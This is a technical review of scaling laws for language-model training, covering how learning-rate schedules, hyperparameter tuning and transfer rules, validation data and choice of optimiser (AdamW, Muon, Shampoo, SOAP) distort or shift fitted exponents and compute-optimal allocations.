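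Both results follow if the benefit of learning-rate decay depends on the compute budget C but not on the model size N. Suppose a constant rate raises the final loss by g(C) compared with a decayed run. At a fixed budget, the whole isoFLOP curve rises by the same amount, so its minimum stays at the same N, whatever the form of g. The lowest loss at each budget also rises by g(C), which varies with C, so the curve of lowest loss against compute changes in both level and slope.

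The kernel formula suggests why the gap should be much the same for all model sizes. If every model uses the same γ, the noise term does not contain N, so removing it only lowers the fitted floor E. Decay also reduces the summed learning rate, by about half for a cosine that ends near zero, and this acts as a constant factor on D. Neither effect changes α or β. The smaller summed learning rate would also explain why decay helps less at small budgets, where the model still has most to learn. The comparison by Porian and colleagues meets the condition of a shared γ, since all models used the same peak rate and batch size, with and without decay.

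A constant gap in nats corresponds to more compute at larger scales, because the reducible loss shrinks. The table assumes that the 0.09-nat gap measured above stays the same at every budget, and it uses the refitted Chinchilla formula to calculate the reducible loss.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Reducible loss with decay (nats) | Compute multiplier from decay |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.67 | 1.3 |
| 10^20 | 0.74 | 1.9 |
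| 10^22 | 0.32 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 0.14 | 16 |

The last rows overstate the effect, because a developer limited to a constant rate would choose a lower one for a larger run. In the kernel model, that retuning changes the exponents. For the task Li and colleagues simulated (s = 0.5, q = 4), their formulas give a reducible loss that falls as C^(−0.29) with the best constant rate and as C^(−0.40) with WSD. The allocation exponent rises from 0.14 to 0.20.

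Nobody has confirmed those shifts in language models, and there is some evidence against the second. The tuned constant-rate runs of Porian and colleagues gave nearly the same allocation exponent as the cosine runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. There is less evidence on the loss exponent. Porian and colleagues fitted an exponent of about 0.1 to the lowest losses of their constant-rate runs, against 0.178 for the refitted Chinchilla formula. The difference has the sign that the kernel model predicts, but the two studies used different text and ranges of compute, and an error in the fitted floor can offset an error in the exponent. In their main experiments, Porian and colleagues tested tuned settings and decay separately but not together, so we can't tell from those experiments how much decay steepens the curve for well-tuned models.

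*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses runs with a constant learning rate to find how long to train each model size, reuses those training lengths for every other schedule, and then fits a separate floor, scale and exponent for the loss under each schedule. This approach is sensible, but it relies on the best split of compute between model size and training length being the same for all schedules up to a constant factor.

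### Why a loss from the middle of a run misleads

A researcher who wants losses at 20 billion and 100 billion tokens could train one model on 100 billion and record its loss at both points. With a cosine schedule, the loss at 20 billion will be too high, because the learning rate is still 91 per cent of its peak, whereas a run whose decay ended there would have finished at 10 per cent.

Two groups confirmed the pattern in 2024, following Hoffmann and colleagues. Hu and colleagues trained a 36-million-parameter model on 20, 40, 60 and 80 tokens per parameter, and the cosine schedule that ended exactly at each length always gave the lowest loss there. Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues (2024) found the same in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, and warned against extrapolating the quick drop in loss near the end of a cosine schedule to longer runs. The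 drop comes from the falling learning rate, which by then is too low for much further progress.

How much the learning-rate schedule distorts a fitted law depends on which loss readings go into the fit. If a study mixes mid-run losses with final ones, the mid-run losses include noise that learning-rate decay has removed from the final ones. The fit then attributes that improvement to the extra training data, which makes β too large and the forecast for a longer run too optimistic. If all the readings come from the early part of a very long schedule, they are all too high by a similar amount, so the fitted loss floor is wrong but the best model sizes are nearly right. Most of the 2020 readings came from the early part of a very long schedule.

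### What it costs to avoid the problem

The direct remedy is to train a separate cosine run for every combination of model size and budget. Porian and colleagues used 2.99 × 10^20 FLOPs to do this, compared with 1.54 × 10^20 for a study with a fixed schedule. Each of their budgets is double the previous one, so all the smaller budgets together take about as much compute as the largest, and a fixed schedule covers most of the smaller ones without extra compute.

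The saving therefore depends on the spacing of the budgets. If each budget were ten times the last, separate runs would use only about a tenth more compute. If each were √2 times the last, they would use more than three times as much.

Porian and colleagues used a further 2.04 × 10^20 FLOPs to tune the learning rate and batch size, which they estimated was roughly what they saved by using constant learning rates on their two datasets. That is a good use of the compute for a developer who only needs the best model size, but forecasting the loss of a run with learning-rate decay still requires measuring the effect of decay.

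WSD reduces the compute this takes. The researcher trains one long run at a constant rate, saves checkpoints, and starts a short decay from each. If each budget is double the previous one and the decay covers the last 20 per cent of each run, the long run and its branches together use about 1.2 times the compute of the largest run alone, compared with about 2 times for separate cosine runs.

The method is only useful if WSD matches cosine, and in the 2024 experiments it did. Hägele and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model at a constant rate, then decayed the rate linearly to zero over the last 20 per cent of steps. At several training lengths, the final loss almost exactly matched that of the best cosine run. Decaying in proportion to one minus the square root of the elapsed fraction of the decay phase did slightly better than a linear decay. In a run of 200,000 steps, 10,000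 steps of decay were enough to match cosine. At a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the average benchmark scores were 46.2 for WSD and 46.3 for cosine. In Hu and colleagues' 36-million-parameter model, a decay over 10 per cent of the tokens was enough, but one over 2.5 per cent was too short.

Averaging the weights of recent checkpoints takes even less compute. When Hägele and colleagues did this during a cosine run, the averaged models' losses largely matched those of shorter cosine runs that ended at the same points. Averaging also improved constant-rate runs considerably, though less than decaying the learning rate did.

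These savings do not guarantee the same fitted law. Hu and colleagues used WSD to fit a scaling law and found that the best ratio of data to parameters was much higher than Chinchilla's, which they attributed to better models. Porian and colleagues object that their own training setup included most of the same improvements and still gave a law close to Chinchilla's. The cause of the disagreement is unknown. It could be the fitting method as easily as the schedule, because Hu and colleagues fitted the whole loss formula, while Porian and colleagues used isoFLOP curves.

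### Predicting the loss under another schedule

Since 2024, researchers have put the schedule into the formula itself. Luo and colleagues start from an observation that partly supports the 2020 conclusion: two runs with the same summed learning rate end with similar losses. They predict the loss of a model at any step as

loss = L₀ + K·S^(−p) − R

S is the learning rate summed over all steps so far, including warmup. The first two terms give the loss of a constant-rate run with the same sum, and R is the further reduction in loss from decaying the learning rate. Each cut in the rate adds to R in proportion to the size of the cut, but gradually, over the steps that follow.

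The formula has seven constants for each model size, and two or three short runs are enough to fit them. In one test, Luo and colleagues fitted it to one constant-learning-rate run and one cosine run, each of 24,000 steps, and predicted the final loss of a 400-million-parameter model after 128,000 steps of cosine training. The error was less than a third of that from a Chinchilla-style fit to the final losses of six cosine runs, and the method used about a fifth of the compute. The formula also predicted the loss of WSD runs, although the fit had included none. It was less accurate at higher peak learning rates and over very long runs.

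Li and colleagues similarly fitted the kernel model to language models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters trained with a stepped schedule, and it predicted the loss curves under cosine and WSD well. Both groups then searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted loss. Each found one that resembled WSD and beat the standard schedules in real training.

Both optimised schedules end far below the usual 10 per cent of the peak rate, but the benefit of this is less clear. In a short run by Porian and colleagues, final learning rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the peak gave losses within 0.004 of each other. Hägele and colleagues found that decaying the rate to zero on a cosine schedule lowered the loss but slightly lowered benchmark scores.

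Luo and colleagues' formula has no term for model size, N, so it can't replace a scaling law. Researchers can use it to convert losses at a fixed model size from one schedule or run length to another before they fit a law across sizes.

Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, fine-tuned a language model to predict a training run's final loss from its full list of settings, including the schedule and the final learning rate. They trained it on 3,225 public runs of models with up to 430 million parameters and tested it on larger models, up to 1.2 billion. Its average error was 0.017 nats on one collection of runs and 0.022 on the other, compared with 0.024 and 0.044 for a Chinchilla formula that uses only N and D. This is weak evidence about schedules, because most of the gain probably came from other settings. The first collection came from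 a comparison of optimisers, and the second varied only the learning rate and batch size at each N and D.

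## Must learning rate and batch size be retuned at every scale?

The best peak learning rate and batch size change as models grow and train for longer, so a study that uses the same values throughout fits a slope that partly reflects bad settings. Several rules now predict much of the change, so researchers don't have to search from scratch at every scale. The rules are least reliable for very small models, which bad settings also hurt most.

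### Why the best settings move

The kernel-regression formula from the previous section explains the effect of training length. Its learning term, (γD)^(−s), favours a high ratio γ of learning rate to batch size, and its noise term, γσ², favours a low one. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives

γ* ∝ D^(−s/(1+s))

A longer run can make the same progress with smaller steps, which leave less noise in the final weights. The best learning rate falls as D^(−1/3) when s = 0.5 and as D^(−1/2) when s = 1.

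The best learning rate also depends on model size, because optimisers such as AdamW change every weight by roughly the same amount per step, however small its gradient. A neuron in a layer of width w adds up w inputs, and the changes to its weights reinforce one another, so one step changes its output by an amount proportional to w. A wider network therefore needs a smaller learning rate. The changes in each layer also accumulate, so adding layers has a similar but weaker effect.

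A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient but, for the same number of tokens, fewer updates. Early in training, gradient noise does little harm and many small updates work best. Later the noise dominates, so larger batches work better in longer runs. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives a best batch size that grows as the square root of the number of tokens, and lists published estimates of the exponent from 0.33 to 0.82. The best batch size also changes within a run. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026) reports that varying it during training consistently beat keeping it constant.

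The two settings also depend on each other, because larger batches allow larger steps. For adaptive optimisers, theory predicts that the best learning rate grows as the square root of the batch size. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) measured an exponent of 0.56 in a 208-million-parameter model. With the learning rate retuned for each batch size, the lowest loss changed by less than 0.004 nats between 256,000 and 2 million tokens per batch. But according to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the best learning rate starts to fall again once the batch is larger than a threshold set by the gradient noise.

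### What transfer rules do

A transfer rule predicts the best settings for a large model from a search on a small one. The best-known rule is maximal update parameterisation, or μP. It rescales the initial weights and the learning rate of each type of layer with the network's width, so that one step changes the output by a similar amount at every width. A researcher can then tune the learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Romanyukov and colleagues cite the original demonstration, in which a search on a model of about 40 million parameters supplied the settings for a model of 6.7 billion and added about 7 per cent to the compute.

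The learning rate needs a separate correction for depth. In a common design, each of L layers multiplies its output by 1/√L and adds it to a running total. If every layer takes a step of the same relative size, the combined change grows as L × 1/√L = √L, so the learning rate should shrink as 1/√L. The hypersphere study tested this on models of 8 to 24 layers, all trained on 10.4 billion tokens. Without the correction, the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as depth increased. With it, the best rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016. The best losses were about the same either way, so the correction reduces the need to search for a learning rate but does not improve an already tuned model.

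These rules do not cover training length. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) used μP to train two mixture-of-experts models of different widths, which use only some of their parameters for each token, on up to 100 billion tokens. At each training length, the best learning rate was the same for both widths, but it fell slightly as the number of tokens grew.

### How fast the best rate falls with training length

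Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of this drift in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*. They found that the optimal learning rate falls as training gets longer, following a scaling law with an exponent of −0.32 for AdamW. They also found that Llama 1 had probably used too high a rate.

The hypersphere study found the same exponent with a variant of the Muon optimiser that rescales each weight matrix to a fixed size after every update. The researchers trained the 208-million-parameter model on 10.4 billion to 166.4 billion tokens, tried eight learning rates at each length, and fitted a parabola to find the best one. The result was

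best learning rate = 24.27 · T^(−0.320)

where T is the number of training tokens. Over that range, the best rate falls from 0.0151 to 0.0062. Sixteen times more tokens lower it by a factor of 16^0.32, or about 2.4. When the researchers left out each length in turn and predicted its best rate from the others, the average error was 1.5 per cent. They built the exponent into a set of transfer rules called HyperP, which also covers width and depth, and suggested that it might be universal.

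Other measurements cast doubt on universality. In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025), the best learning rate fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of steps at a fixed batch size. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found exponents of about −0.25 for data and −0.54 for model size, and the effect of data was much weaker at large batch sizes.

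| Study (fixed batch size) | Exponent for training length | Fall in the best rate over 16 times more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | −0.25 | 2.0 times |
| Bjorck and colleagues; hypersphere study | −0.32 | 2.4 times |
| *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer* | about −0.5 | 4 times |

In the kernel formula, the exponent depends on the difficulty of the task, so there is no strong reason to expect the same value everywhere. A rule with the wrong exponent still does better than a fixed learning rate, but its error grows with the range of token counts. Over a hundredfold increase in tokens, the learning rates given by the −0.32 and −0.5 rules diverge by a factor of 2.3.

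The Step Law seems to show the opposite trend, with the best learning rate rising as D^0.307, but it also lets the batch size grow as D^0.571. By the square-root rule, that growth alone would raise the best rate as D^0.29, so at a fixed batch size the Step Law implies almost no change with training length. This is still a flatter trend than the measurements in the table show. A learning-rate exponent therefore means little unless the study reports how the batch size changed.

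### What a fixed rate does to the fitted line

Suppose a study trains the same model in runs of 10.4 billion to 166.4 billion tokens, all at the same learning rate. If the researchers tuned that rate on the shortest run, it is 2.4 times too high for the longest. Suppose also that the extra loss is proportional to the square of the logarithm of the ratio between the rate used and the best rate, and that a rate twice the best one adds 0.02 nats. The longest run's loss is then 0.033 nats higher than it would be at its best rate.

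In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the data term B/D^β falls from 0.450 to 0.163 nats over this range. The penalty raises the final value to 0.196, so the loss appears to fall more slowly with data than it really does. The table gives the β that a researcher would infer from the two end points, and the allocation exponent that follows from it.

| Run used for tuning | Apparent β | Apparent allocation exponent a |
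|---|---|---|
| Every run separately | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Shortest (10.4 billion tokens) | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Middle (41.6 billion) | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Longest (166.4 billion) | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Tuning the learning rate in the middle of the range distorts the slope least because it raises the loss at both ends. A forecast beyond the range can still be wrong if the planned run uses a well-tuned rate and the fitted runs did not. The assumed penalty is also mild. In the hypersphere study, a rate only 25 per cent above the best one raised the 8-layer model's loss by 0.023 nats.

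The best learning rate also falls as models grow. With the OpenEuroLLM exponents, a study that increases both parameters and tokens tenfold needs a learning rate about six times lower. Along an isoFLOP curve, doubling the model halves the tokens, so the two effects partly cancel and the best rate falls by only about 18 per cent. A fixed learning rate should therefore distort the loss exponent more than the position of the minimum on any one curve, although the minimum can still move if the rate is far from the best.

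### A mismatch that grows with scale

The hypersphere study also measured how much compute a poor rule wastes. The researchers tuned each method once, on the 208-million-parameter model, and then trained larger models of up to 3.8 billion parameters with 50 tokens per parameter. They compared each method with a standard Muon baseline by compute multiplier.

With HyperP, the multiplier rose steadily from about 1 at the smallest size to 1.58 at 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. Without it, the same optimiser was briefly competitive at intermediate sizes, but its multiplier then fell to 0.70, so the baseline could have reached the same loss with 30 per cent less compute. The two versions differ mainly in how the learning rate changes with scale.

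The size of the mismatch between the fixed learning rate and the best one explains the rise and fall. The version without HyperP used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. A finer search found that the best rate for the smallest model was about 0.0155. By HyperP's rule, the best rate falls by a factor of about 4.4 between the smallest and largest models, to roughly 0.0035. The fixed rate was therefore too low for the smallest model, about right for one slightly larger, and nearly three times too high for the largest. That mismatch is large by the standards of a careful sweep, though the paper calls it modest.

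This affects forecasts made from fitted curves. A power law plus a floor, fitted to each method's loss, gave floors of 0.85 nats with HyperP, 1.62 without it and 1.23 for the baseline. All the models learned from the same text, so the true irreducible loss cannot differ by 0.77 nats between them. The fitted floor therefore included a growing tuning error as well as the limit on what any model could learn. The fit had only five model sizes for three constants, so the curve would not have revealed the mistake.

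### Small models need the most tuning

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models below about 100 million parameters follow the scaling law, but only on the fully tuned frontier, meaning the lowest loss that any settings can reach at each size and data budget. Most studies never search widely enough to find this frontier, and many researchers believe that models this small cannot give a reliable scaling law.

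The researchers trained transformers at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters. These sizes include the output layer and the compute for attention but not the input embedding. Each model trained on up to 32 tokens per parameter. For each run, they drew seven settings at random, including batch size, weight decay, warmup length and a peak learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1. They tried 826 to 934 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to models of up to 34 million parameters, used the next two sizes to make decisions about the method, and kept the largest for a final test.

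The amount of tuning decided whether a law appeared at all:

| Combinations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | Clear law, but weak extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate law |

Other choices made an already visible scaling law more accurate. Choosing the best settings separately for each combination of model size and data, instead of following the best run at each size, halved the squared error on the 268-million-parameter models. Adding learning-rate decay cut the error by 98 per cent. Forcing the size and data exponents to be equal slightly reduced the error on the final test but increased it at intermediate sizes. With decay, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, or roughly 0.013 nats per token. These models had eight times as many parameters as the largest in the fit.

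Lourie and colleagues also tried six ways of counting parameters, and each gave a reasonable scaling law. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the counting method accounts for much of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 exponents, because a flexible formula can predict the loss well under several definitions of N and still give a different best model size under each.

### Why larger models are easier to tune

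Good settings became more common as models grew. The share of random combinations that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Model size and the amount of data both contributed, and increasing one helped much more when the other was already large.

The number of settings that mattered also fell. Near the best settings, the loss rises roughly as the square of the distance from them, but only in some directions. The number of such directions is the effective number of hyperparameters, g. The share of random trials that land within a distance r of the optimum is proportional to r^g, so the best of M trials lies at a distance of about M^(−1/g). Its extra loss is therefore

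extra loss ∝ M^(−2/g)

Lourie and colleagues estimated that g fell to one in their larger models. By their formula, 100 trials with two effective hyperparameters are as good as about 14 trials with one, or about 860 with three. (This leaves out the noise from random seeds.)

Running the same number of trials at every size therefore tunes some models better than others. If a small model has three effective hyperparameters and a large one has one, and bad settings raise the loss of both by about the same amount, 16 trials leave the small model roughly 20 times as far above its best loss as the large one. The small models then look worse than they should, so the fitted loss falls too steeply with size and the forecast for a large run is too optimistic. Porian and colleagues corrected an error of this kind by tuning separately for each model size.

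Tuning errors at the ends of the range distort the prediction most. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of the reducible loss at four model sizes, each double the last, and predicts the reducible loss three doublings beyond the largest. If poor tuning raises the reducible loss of the smallest model by 1 per cent, the prediction falls by 1.1 per cent. The same error in the second-smallest model lowers the prediction by only 0.2 per cent, while in the largest model it raises the prediction by 1.6 per cent.

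The extra search at small sizes takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows as the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million.

A researcher who already knows roughly where the best settings lie needs far fewer than 256 trials. In the hypersphere study, which varied only the learning rate, a parabola fitted to five trials put the best rate within about 4 per cent of the estimate from all eight, and the loss within about 0.001 nats. Lourie and colleagues' number is much larger because they searched over seven settings with very wide ranges.

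### Does lower sensitivity make tuning optional at large scale?

The results of Lourie and colleagues seem to conflict with the multiplier of 0.70, which came from a learning-rate error in the larger models, because the two studies measure different things. A margin of 0.1 bits per character is about 0.3 nats per token, several times the gain from ten times more compute at Chinchilla's scale, so a setting within that margin can still waste most of the training compute.

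As with learning-rate decay, a fixed gap in nats corresponds to a larger fraction of the compute at larger scales. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a loss 0.02 nats above the best is equivalent to wasting about 30 per cent of the compute at 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, but only about 7 per cent at 10^18 FLOPs. It is therefore easier to bring a large model within a given number of nats of its best loss, but a forecaster also needs the gap to be smaller.

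Lourie and colleagues modelled how settings affect loss across scales, and their results suggest that the best values depend on scale. They used the smaller models to predict the losses of near-optimal runs at 268 million parameters. Letting the best settings shift with scale cut the squared error by about a third compared with holding them fixed, but letting the sensitivity to those settings change as well gave no improvement. The ranking of these versions depended on details of the fitting, and none came close to the accuracy of the scaling law for tuned models, so the researchers recommend tuning each scale independently.

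The vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens at every model size, so the output layer held 93 per cent of the counted parameters in the smallest model and 19 per cent in the largest. This shift may account for part of the change in sensitivity. The models also did not use μP, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern might differ with it.

Good tuning does not make long extrapolations reliable either. Lourie and colleagues fitted the scaling law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss, which determines the forecast far from the data, varied widely. When they compared two placements of a transformer's normalisation layers, the ranking at large scale depended on whether they let each design have its own irreducible loss.

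### The Step Law below its range

The fourfold error that Romanyukov and colleagues found in the Step Law's learning rates shrank as models grew, from about 5 times at 0.25 million parameters to 3.3 times at 2 million. A scaling study that used the formula would therefore disadvantage its smallest models most. In the first 12 combinations of model size and data, the Step Law's settings gave a typical loss 3.6 per cent above the best in the grid, compared with 0.094 per cent within the law's original range.

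From 815 runs on 25 combinations, they fitted new formulas:

learning rate = 0.0985 · N^(−0.508) · D^0.238

batch size in tokens = 0.00036 · D^0.931

A power law again fitted the best learning rates reasonably well, and the best batch size again depended on the data and not on the model size. The exponents for model size and batch size differed clearly from the originals, while the exponent for data differed only marginally. With the square-root rule, the new formulas imply that the best learning rate falls as D^(−0.23) at a fixed batch size, an exponent close to the OpenEuroLLM value.

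The old and new formulas give the same batch size at about 0.8 billion tokens, just below the smallest data budget in the original study, so a single curve that flattens with scale could explain both sets of batch sizes. The learning rates, however, still differ at 59 million parameters, the smallest model size in the original study. With 20 tokens per parameter, the original formula gives about twice the learning rate of the new one at that size. Model size alone therefore probably does not explain the gap. The other changes that Romanyukov and colleagues made may account for the rest, and they used one random seed throughout.

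### The best rate depends on the validation text

A researcher who retunes at every scale also has to decide which loss to minimise. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters, reports laws for the best learning rate and batch size, fitted to models of about 5 billion and 10 billion total parameters. The fitted law depended strongly on the validation data and on the form of the equation. At a batch of 33 million tokens, it gave a learning rate of 0.00051 when the developers measured loss on held-out training documents, and 0.00082 ± 0.00021 when they averaged over several other validation sets.

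Yandex had changed validation sets because the original law failed a direct test. If the predicted batch size was near the best, halving it and adjusting the learning rate should not have helped. In training runs of 2 trillion tokens, the smaller batch raised the average benchmark score from 63.98 to 64.44 per cent. It did better on ten benchmarks, worse on one and about the same on 48. Yandex also found that loss on held-out training documents agreed with benchmark scores on the ranking of models only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 87 to 94 per cent for loss on the new validation sets.

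The new sets agree partly because the developers selected them for agreement. The result also matters less to someone who forecasts only the loss on text like the training data, because the held-out documents are the right measure for that. But it shows that a model's best learning rate can differ by a factor of 1.6 depending on the text used to measure loss, so a formula from one study may not suit another that uses different text.

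The best settings can also depend on the training text. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* found that small changes to the settings can reverse the ranking of two training datasets. Comparing datasets under the same settings can therefore be unfair, because those settings may suit one dataset better than another.

### Loss curves that coincide

Comparing whole loss curves gives a partial check on whether settings have scaled consistently. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divided each model's training loss by its final value and plotted it against the fraction of training completed. The curves for models of different sizes coincided when the models used μP and had the same learning-rate schedule shape, number of tokens per parameter and AdamW timescale.

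The timescale combines the learning rate η, weight decay λ and batch size B. At each step AdamW shrinks the weights by a factor of (1 − ηλ) and adds a new update, so the weights are a running average of about the last 1/(ηλ) updates. Dividing by the number of steps, D/B, gives the timescale as a fraction of the run:

τ = B/(ηλD)

A short timescale τ lets the model learn quickly but leaves more noise at the end. Bergsma and colleagues changed the learning rate, weight decay or batch size one at a time in a 610-million-parameter model, and runs with equal τ had similar curves whichever setting had changed. At 20 tokens per parameter and a nearly constant τ, curves for models from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters roughly coincided, over a thousandfold range of compute. Curves also coincided for Celerity, a family of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters that Bergsma and colleagues trained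 with matched τ and tokens per parameter, but not for the Llama 2 models, which differ in both.

The timescale also links the learning-rate rule to weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues earlier found that the best τ falls as the number of tokens per parameter to the power 0.52. If the learning rate falls as D^(−0.32) for a fixed model and batch size, weight decay must then fall as D^(−0.16). *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) used both rules to carry settings from 8 tokens per parameter to budgets between 1 and 24, and warns that nobody has shown the combination to be the best. Its loss curves therefore measure how well the models do under these rules, and separate tuning might improve the results.

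Bergsma and colleagues present coinciding curves as a sign of efficient training, and the curves did help them catch a numerical fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run well before the raw loss began to rise. But the match depends on the settings being consistent across sizes, and consistent settings may not be the best ones. By their analysis, a family of models with the same badly chosen τ should also produce matching curves. Dividing by the final loss also removes any difference in the models' final quality. Curves that fail to coincide show that a recipe has drifted, but a researcher still needs a proper search at one or more sizes to know that the original recipe was good.

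## Does a different optimiser change the exponent or only the efficiency?

Most published scaling laws come from models trained with AdamW, but developers now have several alternatives. If a new optimiser saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, a forecaster can shift the old curve by a constant. If the saving grows with scale, the old exponents no longer apply. Experiments so far suggest that Muon, Shampoo and SOAP save a roughly constant fraction across scales, although the size of the saving varies a lot between studies. A newer optimiser, ADANA, seems to improve relative to AdamW as training gets longer, but the best evidence for this comes from models of at most 253 million parameters.

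### How the optimisers differ

AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size.

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients and replaces the result with the nearest matrix that stretches every direction equally, so a few directions cannot dominate the update. Scion is similar but also limits the size of the update. Shampoo keeps statistics on how gradients vary across the rows and columns of each matrix and uses them to rescale the whole gradient. SOAP runs an AdamW-style update in rotated coordinates derived from Shampoo's statistics. Shampoo and SOAP usually need more memory and time per step than AdamW.

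### Five separate fits

In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues compared these five optimisers in over 250 training runs. The models had 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30, 50, 100 or 200 tokens per parameter. One family of models followed the OLMo-2 design and the other the Llama design, and each had its own training text. The researchers tuned every setting on the 50-million-parameter model, then retuned only the learning rate at each larger size.

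When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to each optimiser separately, the constants looked very different:

| Optimiser | α | β | Floor E (nats) | Loss exponent αβ/(α+β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.49 | 0.38 | 2.11 | 0.21 |
| Muon | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| Scion | 0.34 | 0.24 | 1.80 | 0.14 |
| Shampoo | 0.46 | 0.27 | 2.00 | 0.17 |
| SOAP | 0.44 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.16 |

Taken at face value, the five formulas imply that AdamW's reducible loss falls fastest with compute but approaches the highest floor. Within the study's range, though, they nearly agree, all giving a loss of roughly 2.3 to 2.4 nats for a model of a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. With a thousand times more parameters and tokens, the AdamW and Scion formulas differ by about a quarter of a nat, which is more than the entire reducible loss at Chinchilla's scale.

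The constants differ so much because, as in the refit of the Chinchilla data, they can offset one another. If α rises by 0.03, multiplying A by 1.8 leaves the size term A/N^α unchanged at about 270 million parameters, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. At the ends of the range, 50 million and 1.5 billion, the term changes by only about 5 per cent. Many pairs of A and α therefore fit almost equally well, as do many pairs of B and β.

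Volkova and colleagues refitted each law with one run removed at a time. For AdamW, α moved by about 0.03 and A by 4,612 around a value of 4,966. The refitted pairs (A, α) and (B, β) lay along ridges, curves on which A/N^α and B/D^β stayed constant.

The reported spreads also understate the uncertainty, because any two refits share nearly all their data. The standard correction, the jackknife, multiplies the spread among m refits by √(m − 1). If each optimiser had 16 runs, that factor would be nearly 4, and the difference between AdamW's β of 0.38 ± 0.04 and Muon's 0.27 ± 0.03 would be well within the corrected error.

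### One set of exponents for every optimiser

The researchers' remedy is to fit all five constants to AdamW, hold them fixed, and give every other optimiser just two factors:

L = E + A/(ρ_N·N)^α + B/(ρ_D·D)^β

ρ_N and ρ_D measure an optimiser's efficiency relative to AdamW, for which both are 1. A ρ_N above 1 means the optimiser gets the performance of a larger model from N parameters, and a ρ_D above 1 means it gets the benefit of more text from D tokens. Since C = 6ND, the product ρ_N·ρ_D is the compute multiplier at the best split between N and D, excluding the optimiser's own arithmetic.

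| Optimiser | OLMo-2 family: ρ_N | ρ_D | Compute multiplier | Llama family: ρ_N | ρ_D | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 2.0 | 1.02 | 1.41 | 1.4 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.73 | 1.6 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 1.5 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.1 |
| SOAP | 0.95 | 2.57 | 2.4 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.7 |

Almost all of the difference between the optimisers is in ρ_D. With β = 0.38, Muon's ρ_D of 2.08 multiplies the data term by 2.08^(−0.38), or about 0.76. For a billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens, this lowers the loss by about 0.023 nats. Muon's slightly low ρ_N offsets about 0.004 nats of this reduction.

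ρ_D, like any constant factor on D, changes the best split of compute but not the allocation exponent. At the same compute budget, the best model trained with Muon is about 40 per cent larger than the best one trained with AdamW, and it trains on about 30 per cent less text. A developer who switched to Muon but kept AdamW's ratio of tokens to parameters would therefore train a model that is too small.

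The shared law predicts the losses of larger models better than the separate laws do, but it fits the smaller models worse. Volkova and colleagues fitted both versions to models below a billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. The shared law more than halved the mean squared error for every optimiser, so the typical error fell by at least 30 per cent. But on the runs used for fitting, its error was 3 to 27 times that of the separate fits. Some increase is inevitable with two free constants instead of five, but some could come from real differences in exponents, which the shared law doesn't allow. The prediction at 1.5 billion parameters also extends only slightly beyond the data, so it can't show whether the exponents are equal over a thousandfold increase in compute.

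ρ_D also depends on more than the optimiser. Muon's value differs by almost half between the two model families, but both the architecture and the training text changed, so we can't tell which was responsible. The factors also change when training is measured by running time instead of tokens. On a machine with eight H100 chips, SOAP's data factor of 2.57 became a time factor of 1.44, and Muon's 2.08 became 1.01. Muon's ρ_N rose from 0.96 to 1.22 in the same fit, although the models had not changed. Running time grows with model size, so a fit can move part of an optimiser's gain from one factor to the other.

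### Does Muon's advantage hold at larger sizes?

Other studies of Muon disagree about how large the saving is and how it changes with scale. Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted loss to compute alone and found that Muon needed as little as half of AdamW's compute. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that AdamW needed 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens as Muon or SOAP in models of 130 million to 520 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. A saving that shrinks like this would make Muon's exponent worse than AdamW's.

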